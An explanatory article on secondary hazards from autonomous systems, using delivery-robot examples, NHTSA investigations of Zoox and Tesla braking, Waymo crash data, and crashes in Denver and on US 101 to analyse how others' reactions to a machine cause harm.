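# Secondary hazards: when an autonomous system's unusual behaviour leads others to act dangerously

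## What a secondary hazard is

A secondary hazard arises from someone else's reaction to an autonomous system, where the system's own behaviour would not have caused the harm by itself. In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot stops in the middle of a pavement because a bin is in its way. A pedestrian steps into the road to get past, and a cyclist swerves to avoid the pedestrian, hits a parked van and breaks a wrist. The cyclist would have ridden on if the robot had not stopped, but the same stop on an empty pavement would have hurt nobody.

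Any machine that works among people or other machines can start a chain like this, including cars, aircraft automation and warehouse robots. Such chains are easy to overlook because engineers assessing a machine's dangers tend to look for breakdowns and collisions, and the delivery robot had neither.

A secondary hazard starts from behaviour by an autonomous system that would harm nobody unless someone reacted to it. The clearest statement of the idea is in the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (2021), guidance for engineers who have to show that a robot or other autonomous system is safe. According to the guidance, unusual or unexpected behaviour need not be directly hazardous, but it "may provoke behaviour in another system or human that is potentially hazardous". This is offered as a point to bear in mind during a hazard analysis (the systematic search for ways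 in which a system could contribute to harm), for which the guidance suggests established techniques and simulation. The guidance doesn't use the name "secondary hazard", and its definition is looser because, read literally, the wording requires only that the behaviour be harmless to the robot itself.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The other terms build on these definitions. A direct hazard is one that the system creates by its own action or failure to act, such as driving into a pedestrian. The reacting party is the person or machine whose reaction to the system creates a secondary hazard. In the pavement example, the reacting party is the pedestrian, and the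 secondary hazard is a person walking in the carriageway.

The pedestrian could also have been a second robot. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* points out that a system may be considered safe in itself, yet unsafe behaviour can still emerge from its interactions with other systems, whether autonomous or manually controlled.

### The five links of the chain

Each chain runs through the same five links, and each link offers a place to break it.

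1. The system behaves in some way: the robot halts in the middle of the pavement. Its designers could have it pull over to the wall before it stops, or keep it off pavements too narrow to pass it on.
2. Other people perceive the behaviour, usually in part. The pedestrian sees a machine standing still and cannot see the bin in front of it. Warning lights and a clear line of sight help here, and they also buy time for everything that comes later.
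3. They infer something from what they perceive. The pedestrian concludes that the robot has broken down and will not move again. A robot that showed it was about to set off would have prompted a different guess.
4. They act. The pedestrian steps off the kerb without looking back. More room on the pavement would have made the step unnecessary. Where the reacting party is a pilot or a plant operator, training can change the response; nobody trains passers-by.
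5. Harm follows, or does not. The cyclist swerves into a van. A slower cyclist, or a cycle lane with nothing parked beside it, might have turned the same swerve into a fright.

The middle links can repeat. The cyclist also saw a person in the road, inferred that the person would keep walking, and acted on that inference, so the pedestrian's reaction set off another. Analysts who stopped at the first person to react would have found a pedestrian in the road but missed the broken wrist.

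Some links are better places to intervene than others. ISO/IEC ranks safer design first among measures for reducing risk, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because people may not follow it. This ranking matters even more for secondary hazards, because the person who reacts is often not a user and has never seen a manual, whereas changing where the robot stops works for everyone who passes.

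The usual proposal for the third link is to make the machine's behaviour easier to understand. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf argue in *Considering human/machine interactions* that automated vehicles must behave comprehensibly so that people will behave sensibly around them. They describe external displays that show pedestrians whether the car is about to move or is waiting for them to cross. But a pedestrian who trusts the display may walk past the waiting car into the path of a driver in the next lane, who has no such display and does not intend to stop. Under a general ISO/IEC rule, a measure chosen against one risk should not result in another intolerable risk. This rule also counts against an easy fix at the first link, programming a robot never to stop on pavements, because the robot would sooner or later drive into someone.

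### Why the behaviour need not be a fault

Some secondary hazards begin with an error by the autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car at a roundabout whose software detects a cyclist who is not there. The car stops unexpectedly, which could lead to a rear-end collision. According to the guidance, this would be less severe than a collision with a real cyclist. That difference matters when deciding whether to tune a car to stop less often.

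A secondary hazard can also arise without such an error. In the same guidance, Hawkins and colleagues consider the choices open to a robot that meets an object on its planned path. They mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard even when the robot has correctly detected a real object. Stopping may well be the robot's best choice in that case.

Standards for road vehicles have moved in this direction too. ISO 26262, the older standard on electrical and electronic faults in cars, defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. The later standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in that definition because a system without such faults can still behave dangerously. It lists "divergent human expectations" among the causes and notes that the behaviour a developer intended may not match what the driver expects. In York's guidance for the car industry,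 Hawkins likewise lists failures of interaction between a vehicle and its environment as a source of deviations, along with errors in specification.

The ISO definition still fits secondary hazards awkwardly. It makes the vehicle's hazardous behaviour the cause of the hazard and treats people's failure to bring the situation under control as a contributing factor, never as the source. This works for a car that brakes for no reason, but much less well for a careful, lawful stop, which an analyst would first have to class as hazardous behaviour. With York's sentence, the analyst can skip this step, because it covers cases where the behaviour is blameless and the danger comes entirely from how others react.

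Whether behaviour is unusual therefore depends on what observers expect as well as on what the machine does. An automated car that comes to a complete halt at every stop line obeys the law, but in a town where most drivers roll through, the driver behind may expect it to roll and run into it. The same stop would surprise nobody in a town where everyone halts. Expectations also change with experience. TRL, a British transport research organisation, set up a simulator trial out of concern that drivers who know automated vehicles are risk-averse and rule-abiding may drive differently around them, which could affect safety. Even when drivers expect this caution, it can still provoke a dangerous manoeuvre.

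A halt can help cause a crash even if the car's maker is not at fault. The driver who followed too closely may carry all the legal blame.

### Surprise and startle

People often use these two words for the same thing, and they act on different links of the chain.

Surprise is a mismatch between what an observer expected and what happened. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, use a similar definition and add that surprise lasts longer than startle. Surprise interrupts what a person was doing and makes them try to work out what is going on, which the third link covers. Startle begins with a fast, involuntary reflex to a sudden and intense stimulus. According to Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*,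 the reflex typically comes within 100 milliseconds and includes a blink, raised shoulders, bending elbows and closing fingers. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows. Because the reflex leaves no time for inference, a cyclist whose elbows bend and hands clench at a robot's sudden siren may change course before thinking anything about the robot.

Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Chen and colleagues designed a lightning strike for their simulator experiment, with a flash and loud thunder, that was highly startling but not very surprising, because the pilots had read a forecast of thunderstorms for that night. In another scenario the main flight display went black, which was meant to surprise the pilots, though there was little to startle them. The delivery robot's silent halt is also more surprising than startling.

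Aviation reports suggest that surprise is more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a count of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many of them may have been surprise instead. These counts depend on what people wrote in their reports, and they don't show how often either response made matters worse.

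Whether startle or surprise does more damage is less clear. Annemarie Landman, a co-author of the simulator study, told Montague that she doubts any aircraft has ever crashed because of a flinch. She thinks the next stage matters, when a highly stressed person has to resolve the mismatch between what they see and what they expect. In the study, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios while doing a listening task with spoken numbers. Those who reported more startle processed the numbers more slowly, while reported surprise had no significant association with performance. This conflicts with Landman's view less than it seems to, because the study counts the stress that follows the reflex as part of startle, and she doubts only the effect of the reflex itself. Responding slowly to spoken numbers is also quite different from making a wrong move at the controls, and Chen and colleagues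 themselves call for better ways of inducing surprise in a simulator. Later methods for estimating how people react include models that quantify surprise, but the distinction between startle and surprise is already useful in practice. For example, softening a siren reduces startle but doesn't help a pedestrian misled by a silent halt.

### What is not a secondary hazard

Plain obstruction is the concept closest to a secondary hazard. If a pedestrian waits behind a stopped robot and misses a bus, the delay matters, but it is not harm in ISO/IEC's sense and nobody has done anything dangerous. A harder case is a wheelchair user who is halfway across a road when a robot stops on the dropped kerb ahead of her. She cannot get off the road, and the lights change. This hazard is direct, because the robot's failure to move put her in danger, not anyone's reaction to it. If she had turned and wheeled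 along the gutter towards the next dropped kerb, the hazard would be secondary, because the danger would have come from her response to the obstruction.

Deliberate misuse, such as tipping a robot into the road for fun, is not a response to anything the system did. ISO's standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it treats as abuse, but covers foreseeable misuse, including misuse by other road users. A driver who pulls out in front of an automated car because such cars always brake is a borderline case. Bloomfield and colleagues list this kind of exploitation under the abuse of cautious vehicles, and the driver does act on purpose. But he wants to get ahead, means no harm and would not try it on a human driver who might refuse to yield. The car's known caution prompts the manoeuvre, so if the car brakes and the vehicle behind runs into it, the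 case is a secondary hazard. It would not be one if the driver had pulled out to stage a crash for the insurance money.

The similar phrase "secondary crash" usually means a crash in the aftermath of an earlier one, for example when a driver runs into the tailback. The chain then starts from an event that has already done harm. An automated car might also brush a traffic cone, stop in its lane as a precaution, and cause the next driver to swerve into a lorry. This is a secondary hazard, even though there was strictly a minor first collision, because the driver reacted to the stop and would have done the same if there had been no cone.

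Physical contact is a poor guide for distinguishing a direct collision from a secondary hazard. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes. It counts a vehicle as involved if it strikes something, or if its braking, steering or acceleration contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact. The reports can therefore include a car that touched nothing, and their total mixes direct and secondary hazards.

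A better test is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if others had responded with ordinary competence. If an automated car cuts in and brakes so hard that no driver behind could have stopped, the hazard is direct, even though the car behind hits the automated one. If the driver behind had ample room but looked up late or swerved into the next lane, the hazard is secondary, since a late response counts as a reaction just as a wrong one does. In some cases an alert driver would have stopped and an average one would not, and the test gives a single answer only once the analyst specifies which driver is the standard.

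## Unexpected hard braking and the vehicle behind

When a car brakes hard for no good reason, the vehicle behind may hit it. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how close that vehicle is, how fast it is going and how soon its driver responds. NHTSA's compulsory crash reports and its investigations of Zoox and Tesla over unexpected braking document this kind of secondary hazard unusually well.

### The Zoox investigation

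Zoox, a California company, develops robotaxis, which are taxis driven by an automated driving system instead of a person. Such a system consists of hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, without a human driver's attention. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars in separate crashes four days apart. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board.

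The chronology that Zoox later filed with NHTSA describes both crashes. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. Claims Journal (2025) reported that this unnecessary braking could occur when the car's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Braking then is dangerous because anyone waiting behind the car expects it to pull away.

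In the San Francisco crash on 28 April, the Zoox car braked in response to the motorcycle that then hit it. The motorcyclist was riding between lanes of traffic, came round other vehicles, closed quickly on the car and crossed behind it from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which put the car in the rider's way.

Braking is a sensible default for a predicted collision, since most of the things a car can hit are in front of it. When the threat is from behind, braking can make a collision more likely and more severe. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a rider 10 m behind it is doing 20 m/s and intends to pass. If the car holds its speed, the rider has two seconds to move aside before reaching the bumper, and would hit it at a closing speed of only 5 m/s if they failed to. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop,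 the rider reaches the bumper in 1.1 seconds at a closing speed of about 13 m/s, before many riders would have touched their own brakes.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Zoox, PE24015, on 10 May 2024. Its letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), noted that in both crashes the car had braked for a road user whose front edge was level with or behind its own. The letter described the risk as particularly acute for people behind, who could not reasonably anticipate the braking or react to it. NHTSA asked Zoox how many times its system had braked harder than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) and how many miles it had driven. It also asked what warning, if any, people outside the car would have had, and how the braking had helped to avoid a collision or make one less severe.

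The answers revealed more crashes than the first two. NHTSA's closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), reports that the agency analysed the system's hard-braking events and determined that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist), and three caused injury. One did not meet the threshold for compulsory crash reporting, so a search of the crash reports alone would have missed it.

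Zoox filed recall 25E-019, covering 258 units, on 13 March 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) records that Zoox had finished updating its driverless fleet by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

Zoox did not agree that there was a defect. In its filing, the company took the preliminary view that neither braking problem posed an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely to arise and the severity was low. The situations may well have been unlikely for a fleet of 258, but they would arise more often as the fleet grew. The claim of low severity is harder to accept when three of four collisions injured someone. Zoox also told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024. That is encouraging evidence for the fixes, but the company had put temporary containment measures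 in place the day after each crash, so it is weak evidence of how often the original software would have braked this way.

Whether these hazards were secondary depends on distances and response times, which can be worked out with simple arithmetic. By the test of ordinary competence, a hazard is direct if nobody behind could have stopped in time. NHTSA's description of people unable to react suggests that these hazards were direct. But a motorcyclist who closes fast on a car in traffic has already left less room than an ordinarily competent rider would.

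### How hard is too hard?

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with 15 m between them, so the second is one second behind the first. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s².

If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary, it needs 37.5 m to stop. The follower covers 22.5 m before responding and another 16.1 m while braking, for a total of 38.6 m. The gap shrinks to about 9 m roughly 2.6 seconds after the leader begins to brake, when both vehicles are travelling at about 7 m/s. It then widens because the follower is braking harder, and the vehicles stop about 14 m apart.

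If the leader brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 16.1 m. Adding the original gap gives the follower 31.1 m of road, but it still needs 38.6 m to stop. Also braking at 7 m/s², the follower is 7.5 m short, so it hits the stationary leader at √(2 × 7 × 7.5), or about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

When both vehicles brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out, so the follower avoids a collision only if the gap is at least as long as the distance it covers before responding, which here is 22.5 m. With a gap of 15 m, the follower would have had to respond within one second.

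The table repeats the calculation for other response times and for braking at 0.4 g, the threshold NHTSA used. Each entry gives the narrowest gap or, if the vehicles collide, the closing speed at impact.

| Follower responds after | Leader brakes at 3 m/s² | Leader brakes at 3.9 m/s² (0.4 g) | Leader brakes at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 12 m | 11 m | bumpers just touch |
| 1.5 s | 9 m | 5 m | hits at 10 m/s |
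| 2.5 s | hits at 3 m/s | hits at 9 m/s | hits at 14 m/s |

A driver who responds after 1.5 seconds will hit the vehicle ahead if it brakes harder than about 4.8 m/s², and will otherwise stop in time. The 0.4 g threshold is a little lower, so in this example it would flag braking that an average follower survives with 5 m to spare as well as braking that causes a collision. That seems a reasonable level for an investigator to start counting braking events from.

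In the bottom row, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond hits even a leader who brakes at an everyday rate, so the late response causes that crash. The top right-hand entry shows the reverse. When the leader brakes at 7 m/s², only a driver who responds within a second avoids a crash, so at this distance the hard braking causes even an ordinary driver to crash. One could still argue that the ordinary driver should have kept a two-second gap, which at this speed is 30 m and would have been enough. Whether the hazard counts as direct or secondary then depends on whether the standard driver follows at the recommended distance or at the distance people actually keep.

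Real drivers steer as well as brake, rarely reach full braking at once, and respond later to braking they had no reason to expect, so assuming a single response time of 1.5 seconds makes a car that brakes for no reason look safer than it is.

Automated cars still need to brake hard in some emergencies. At 15 m/s, a car limited to 3 m/s² needs 21 m more to stop than one braking at 7 m/s². If a child steps out 25 m ahead, the first car hits the child and the second stops with 9 m to spare. Reducing the risk to the vehicle behind therefore depends on braking hard less often, which a car can do by distinguishing a cyclist beside it from one in front of it, or by slowing earlier so that moderate braking is enough.

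### Phantom braking in driver-assistance cars

Phantom braking, in the strict sense, is braking by an automated function for an obstacle or threat that is not there. Neither Zoox crash in April 2024 fits that definition. In Las Vegas, the software overreacted to a real cyclist. The San Francisco case comes closer because the software wrongly predicted a collision, although the rider was real.

The term became common through complaints about Tesla cars, which have driver-assistance functions that control speed and sometimes steering while a human driver supervises. On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. It estimated that 416,000 cars were affected, and nobody had reported a crash.

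NHTSA's investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas ran for more than four years. By the time it closed on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA and Tesla had received about 25,900 complaints, excluding duplicates. In the typical complaint described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car on a fast road, under adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced functions, loses 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it. Many complainants mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

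Those numbers fit the arithmetic above. A loss of 15 mph over two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². A driver behind who did nothing during those two seconds would lose about 7 m of gap, which is uncomfortable on a fast road but leaves time to react if the original gap was reasonable. The ranges also include a loss of 20 mph in one second, which is harsher than most emergency stops, though complainants were presumably estimating from memory.

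NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It found that the slowing had not reduced the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision, but stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. It was cautious about the cause, noting that some of Tesla's data corresponded with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain much of that fall, but fading publicity may also explain some of it, because complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

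The case establishes only that unexpected slowing of this size, in cars whose drivers could cancel it by pressing the accelerator, produced a great many complaints and no identified collision. Near misses are largely absent from the record, because a driver behind who swerved and avoided a crash would have had little reason to file a complaint about somebody else's car. The result does not transfer to robotaxis, because the supervising drivers in the Tesla complaints cancelled the slowing within a second or two, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that.

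### Strikes from behind in robotaxi crash reports

Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and other drivers often hit its cars from behind. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examines the crash reports Waymo sent to NHTSA between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It focuses on 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

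The details of those 48 crashes suggest causes other than strange braking by Waymo's cars. In 24 of them, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where drivers expect cars to stop. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, six a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four a Waymo that had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. In the last, a speeding car ran into a line of stationary traffic.

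Only three reports suggest unusual braking. In one, a Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In another, a Waymo started to move, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, for reasons the company did not give. In the third, which the newsletter left out of the 48 crashes because fault was unclear, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, possibly surprising the driver behind. The true number could be higher, because Waymo wrote all of these reports itself, and a report that says only that the car was slowing does not show how sharply it braked.

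If a car brakes late and hard for an amber light that the driver behind expected it to run, the crash report may still describe the car as stopped at a signal. Unexpected hard braking may therefore have contributed to some of the 24 crashes, though not to any in which the car had already been standing for ten seconds.

A second reason not to read too much into the share of strikes from behind is that a share rises when other kinds of crash become rarer. In its own comparison, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. At intersections, it counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about a sixth of the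 human total and nearly half of Waymo's, even though Waymo has only about half as many of them per mile.

The smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes has two possible explanations. A car can avoid driving into others far more easily than it can stop others driving into it, so one would expect these crashes to fall least even if Waymo braked perfectly. Unusual braking would also make the reduction smaller. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

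An independent study comes closer because it counts the two roles separately. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

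In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more. This result doesn't support the idea that robotaxis attract rear-end crashes, but it doesn't rule out that their braking style causes some.

The appendix to the same study contains the closest thing to a count of secondary hazards on the road. It covers all companies' automated vehicles, including those with a safety driver. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in three, but the researchers judged it the primary contributor, or possibly so, in seven. So in at least four crashes, they thought the automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor even though it had not run into anyone. That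 number is small and depends on how the researchers read short accounts written by the companies. It also leaves out any crashes in which the automated vehicle contributed without being the main cause.

The two Zoox crashes would not be among those 53, because the researchers classed any crash involving a motorcyclist as a motorcycle crash, regardless of the direction of impact. They found five motorcycle crashes serious enough to include, and did not judge the automated vehicle the primary contributor in any of them. Their study period includes April 2024, but the two Zoox crashes may have fallen below their reporting threshold.

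The overall safety comparisons have limits. Only about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had anyone inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show these cars to be safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The results cover only Waymo, not Zoox or Tesla.

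The most important gap for secondary hazards is that Waymo's own comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. It does so because police records of human crashes do not list untouched vehicles. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes cases where a driver reacts to the robotaxi and hits someone else. Two of the 78 serious crashes in the newsletter's review were of this type. In one, a driver ran into a vehicle two places behind a Waymo; the other began with a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane.

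### What a striking ratio can and cannot tell

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, uses reports from all companies to compare how often an automated vehicle is the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash with how often it is the one struck. This comparison doesn't require mileage data. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that caused a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because an ordinary rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Leaving out the dominant operator gave a similar ratio, 0.143, but a wider interval, from 0 to 0.45.

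Turning this into a statement about safety requires a method called quasi-induced exposure. Nobody knows how many miles most of these companies have driven, so the method estimates the amount of driving from how often others struck their vehicles, because a vehicle that is not at fault should be hit roughly in proportion to how much it is on the road. If a group of vehicles strikes others much less often than it is struck, it rarely hits others for the amount it drives.

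Abrupt braking would break the assumption that the number of times others strike a fleet's cars reflects the fleet's time on the road. Suppose the fleet's cars strike others 12 times and others strike them 100 times, giving a ratio of 0.12. If 40 of those 100 strikes happened only because the fleet's cars braked without warning, only the other 60 reflect time on the road. The ratio should then be 0.20, so the abrupt braking has made the fleet look better. Jang notes that this bias would overstate the difference from human drivers.

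Jang also looked for signs of the bias and concludes that the data do not show it in rear-end crashes. In other kinds of crash, automated vehicles were stationary when hit far more often than human-driven vehicles were. In rear-end crashes, however, 52% of the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones.

This check seems weak because it measures whether cars were stationary, while abrupt braking happens when a car is moving. If fewer of the automated vehicles were stationary when another vehicle hit them, more were still moving, as would happen if drivers behind hit them while they were braking. Slow turns or the kinds of street that robotaxis use could equally explain the difference. In the worked example above, the follower hits the hard-braking leader a few hundredths of a second after the leader stops, so a report might describe the leader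 as either stopped or moving.

Even a perfect ratio would describe who hit whom but not why. The preprint shows that the companies' wording can obscure who hit whom. Jang used a language model to code the written accounts, and it identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact areas showed that it was. Jang therefore based the ratio on the contact areas. The sharpness of the braking can't be cross-checked in the same way, because the public reports don't give a braking rate. Finding out whether odd braking causes crashes would take the sort of data NHTSA demanded from Zoox: every hard-braking event, including those that ended harmlessly, with the miles driven and the position of whoever was behind.

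### Fault and causal contribution

On 27 August 2026 a driver on West 8th Avenue in Denver ran into the back of a stationary car and pushed it into a stationary Waymo with nobody inside. As Westword (2026) reported, nobody was seriously injured, and the police cited that driver for following too closely.

The two human drivers blamed the Waymo, saying it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car had stopped to give way to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who then crossed safely. It also told the local station Denver7 that the car had been at a complete stop (*What to do if you're in a crash with a Waymo*). One of the drivers reported seeing nobody crossing. The intersection has no stop sign or marked crosswalk, but Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at intersections with or without markings.

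These statements could all be true at once. A driver two cars back may not be able to see a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in front of the first car, and a lawful stop for that pedestrian would then seem to have no reason.

The citation settles the legal question of whether the last driver kept enough distance, but not whether the Waymo's behaviour helped cause the crash. A driver can follow too closely for years without hitting anything until a car ahead does something unexpected. A police spokesperson also said, "There is no indication that the Waymo vehicle caused the crash," but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

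For making cars safer, it is more useful to compare the Waymo with a careful human driver yielding to the same pedestrian than to ask whether its stop caused the crash at all. The stop was almost certainly a cause in the loosest sense, because the middle car would probably not have been standing there otherwise, but in that sense a car waiting at a red light also causes the crash behind it. If the Waymo slowed no later and no harder than the careful driver would have, it added nothing to the ordinary risk of yielding. It made the crash more likely if it braked at 7 m/s² where 3 m/s² would have been enough, though the stop would still have been lawful.

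According to the police, the middle car had already stopped when the third vehicle hit it. This favours Waymo, because it means at least one driver responded in time. It suggests that an ordinarily competent driver could handle the stop, which would make it a secondary hazard at most. The stop may still have been abrupt, since the middle driver may have been well back or unusually alert. Waymo's record of its car's speed in the last few seconds would be better evidence of how hard it braked than any witness's account.

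In the Zoox investigation, NHTSA determined that the cars had contributed to four collisions. Its closing summary did not rule on whether the motorcyclists had broken any traffic law. A court might well have blamed a motorcyclist who accelerated to overtake, or one who came up fast between lanes. If Zoox and the agency had considered only who ran into whom, they would have recorded two riders hitting the back of a car and left the braking software unchanged.

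## A robotaxi stopped on a freeway

In October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane on US 101 in San Francisco and stayed there, and a pickup truck fell off the freeway without ever touching it. A car stopped in a lane endangers every vehicle that approaches until it moves, whereas hard braking endangers the vehicle behind for only a few seconds.

### The crash on US 101

Waymo reported to NHTSA (*Report 30270-11997*) that shortly after nine on a wet morning, a car carrying a passenger and no driver went up an on-ramp and halted at the stop sign where the ramp joins the freeway. It then drove about 30 m along the right-hand lane and stopped where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI attributes this to a routing error. Waymo was testing freeway driving at the time but had not cleared this car for it.

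Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, two buses and two cars came off the ramp and passed the Waymo on its left. Then a white SUV came past the stop sign and moved left to do the same. Its front left corner hit the right side of a pickup in that lane. The pickup veered out of control across the right-hand lane, broke through the barrier of a bridge and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

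The stop started the chain of events, and its timing made it worse than necessary. The car had already stopped 30 m earlier at a stop sign, where drivers expect stationary cars and approach slowly. If it had stayed there, it would have blocked the ramp and annoyed people, but nobody would have had to join fast traffic to get round it.

Waymo's account includes no statement from the SUV's driver, so what the driver saw and thought is mostly guesswork. A driver joining a freeway looks over the left shoulder for a gap and expects any car ahead in the right-hand lane to be pulling away. In rain, a stationary car is hard to tell from a slow one unless its hazard lights are flashing, and Waymo did not mention hazard lights in its report. At some point the SUV's driver must have concluded that the Waymo was in the way, and moved left.

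That move was harder than an ordinary merge. Waymo gave no speeds for the SUV or the pickup, so suppose that traffic in the next lane is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) and that the SUV pulls away from the stop sign at 2 m/s². If the right-hand lane is clear, the SUV reaches 20 m/s after 100 m and can then change lanes at the speed of the traffic or stay where it is. If a car is stopped 30 m ahead, the SUV has to move over after about 20 m, when it is doing only 9 m/s. A pickup approaching in the next lane then closes at 11 m/s and gains about 31 m before their speeds match, even if the SUV keeps accelerating. The SUV's driver has to look over one shoulder to judge that gap while steering round the stopped car. The point of contact suggests that the driver did not judge the gap at all, because the pickup seems to have been alongside already and the driver probably had not seen it.

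The collision was severe because only one lane and a railing separated the pickup from a drop. On a level road with a shoulder, the same contact between a front corner and a door might have caused only a scrape.

### Why four safe passes did not make the stop safe

Four vehicles had passed without trouble, but that is very weak evidence that the stop was safe enough. Suppose each passing driver has the same chance p of crashing. The chance of four clean passes in a row is then (1 − p)⁴, which is 96% if p is one in 100, 41% if p is one in five, and about 6% even if p is one in two.

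The four vehicles were not a typical sample either. Two were buses, whose drivers sit high and merge often as part of their job. Passing a stopped car is easy when the next lane is empty, so a clean pass then is little evidence of what happens when a pickup is alongside.

The risk of a crash also grows the longer the car stays stopped. Four vehicles in 138 seconds is about one every 35 seconds. At that rate, about 78 vehicles would encounter a car stopped for 45 minutes, and if each had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash would be 54%. Stops can last that long. Understanding AI recounts that a passenger in Miami wrote in March 2026 that construction had brought their Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until it could be towed, and several cars had to swerve,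 but nobody crashed.

Four of the five drivers got past the robotaxi stopped on US 101, so the stop was a secondary hazard by the test of ordinary competence.

The SUV's driver may well be legally to blame for an unsafe lane change, but that doesn't settle whether the Waymo should have been there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested to Understanding AI that a robotaxi's choice of stopping place can be assessed by whether it was lawful to stop there and whether a taxi would have done so. A careful taxi driver might have yielded to the pedestrian in Denver, as the Waymo there did, but one who had taken the wrong ramp onto US 101 would have driven to the next exit.

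The Waymo could probably have done that too, since after the crash its passenger got out and the car drove off along the freeway in autonomous mode. In the form it sent to NHTSA, Waymo also stated that the car was within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work). That is hard to reconcile with the car not being cleared for freeways, unless the software was built for freeways and only this vehicle lacked permission to use them. Waymo did not explain in the form why the car stopped or what allowed it to move again.

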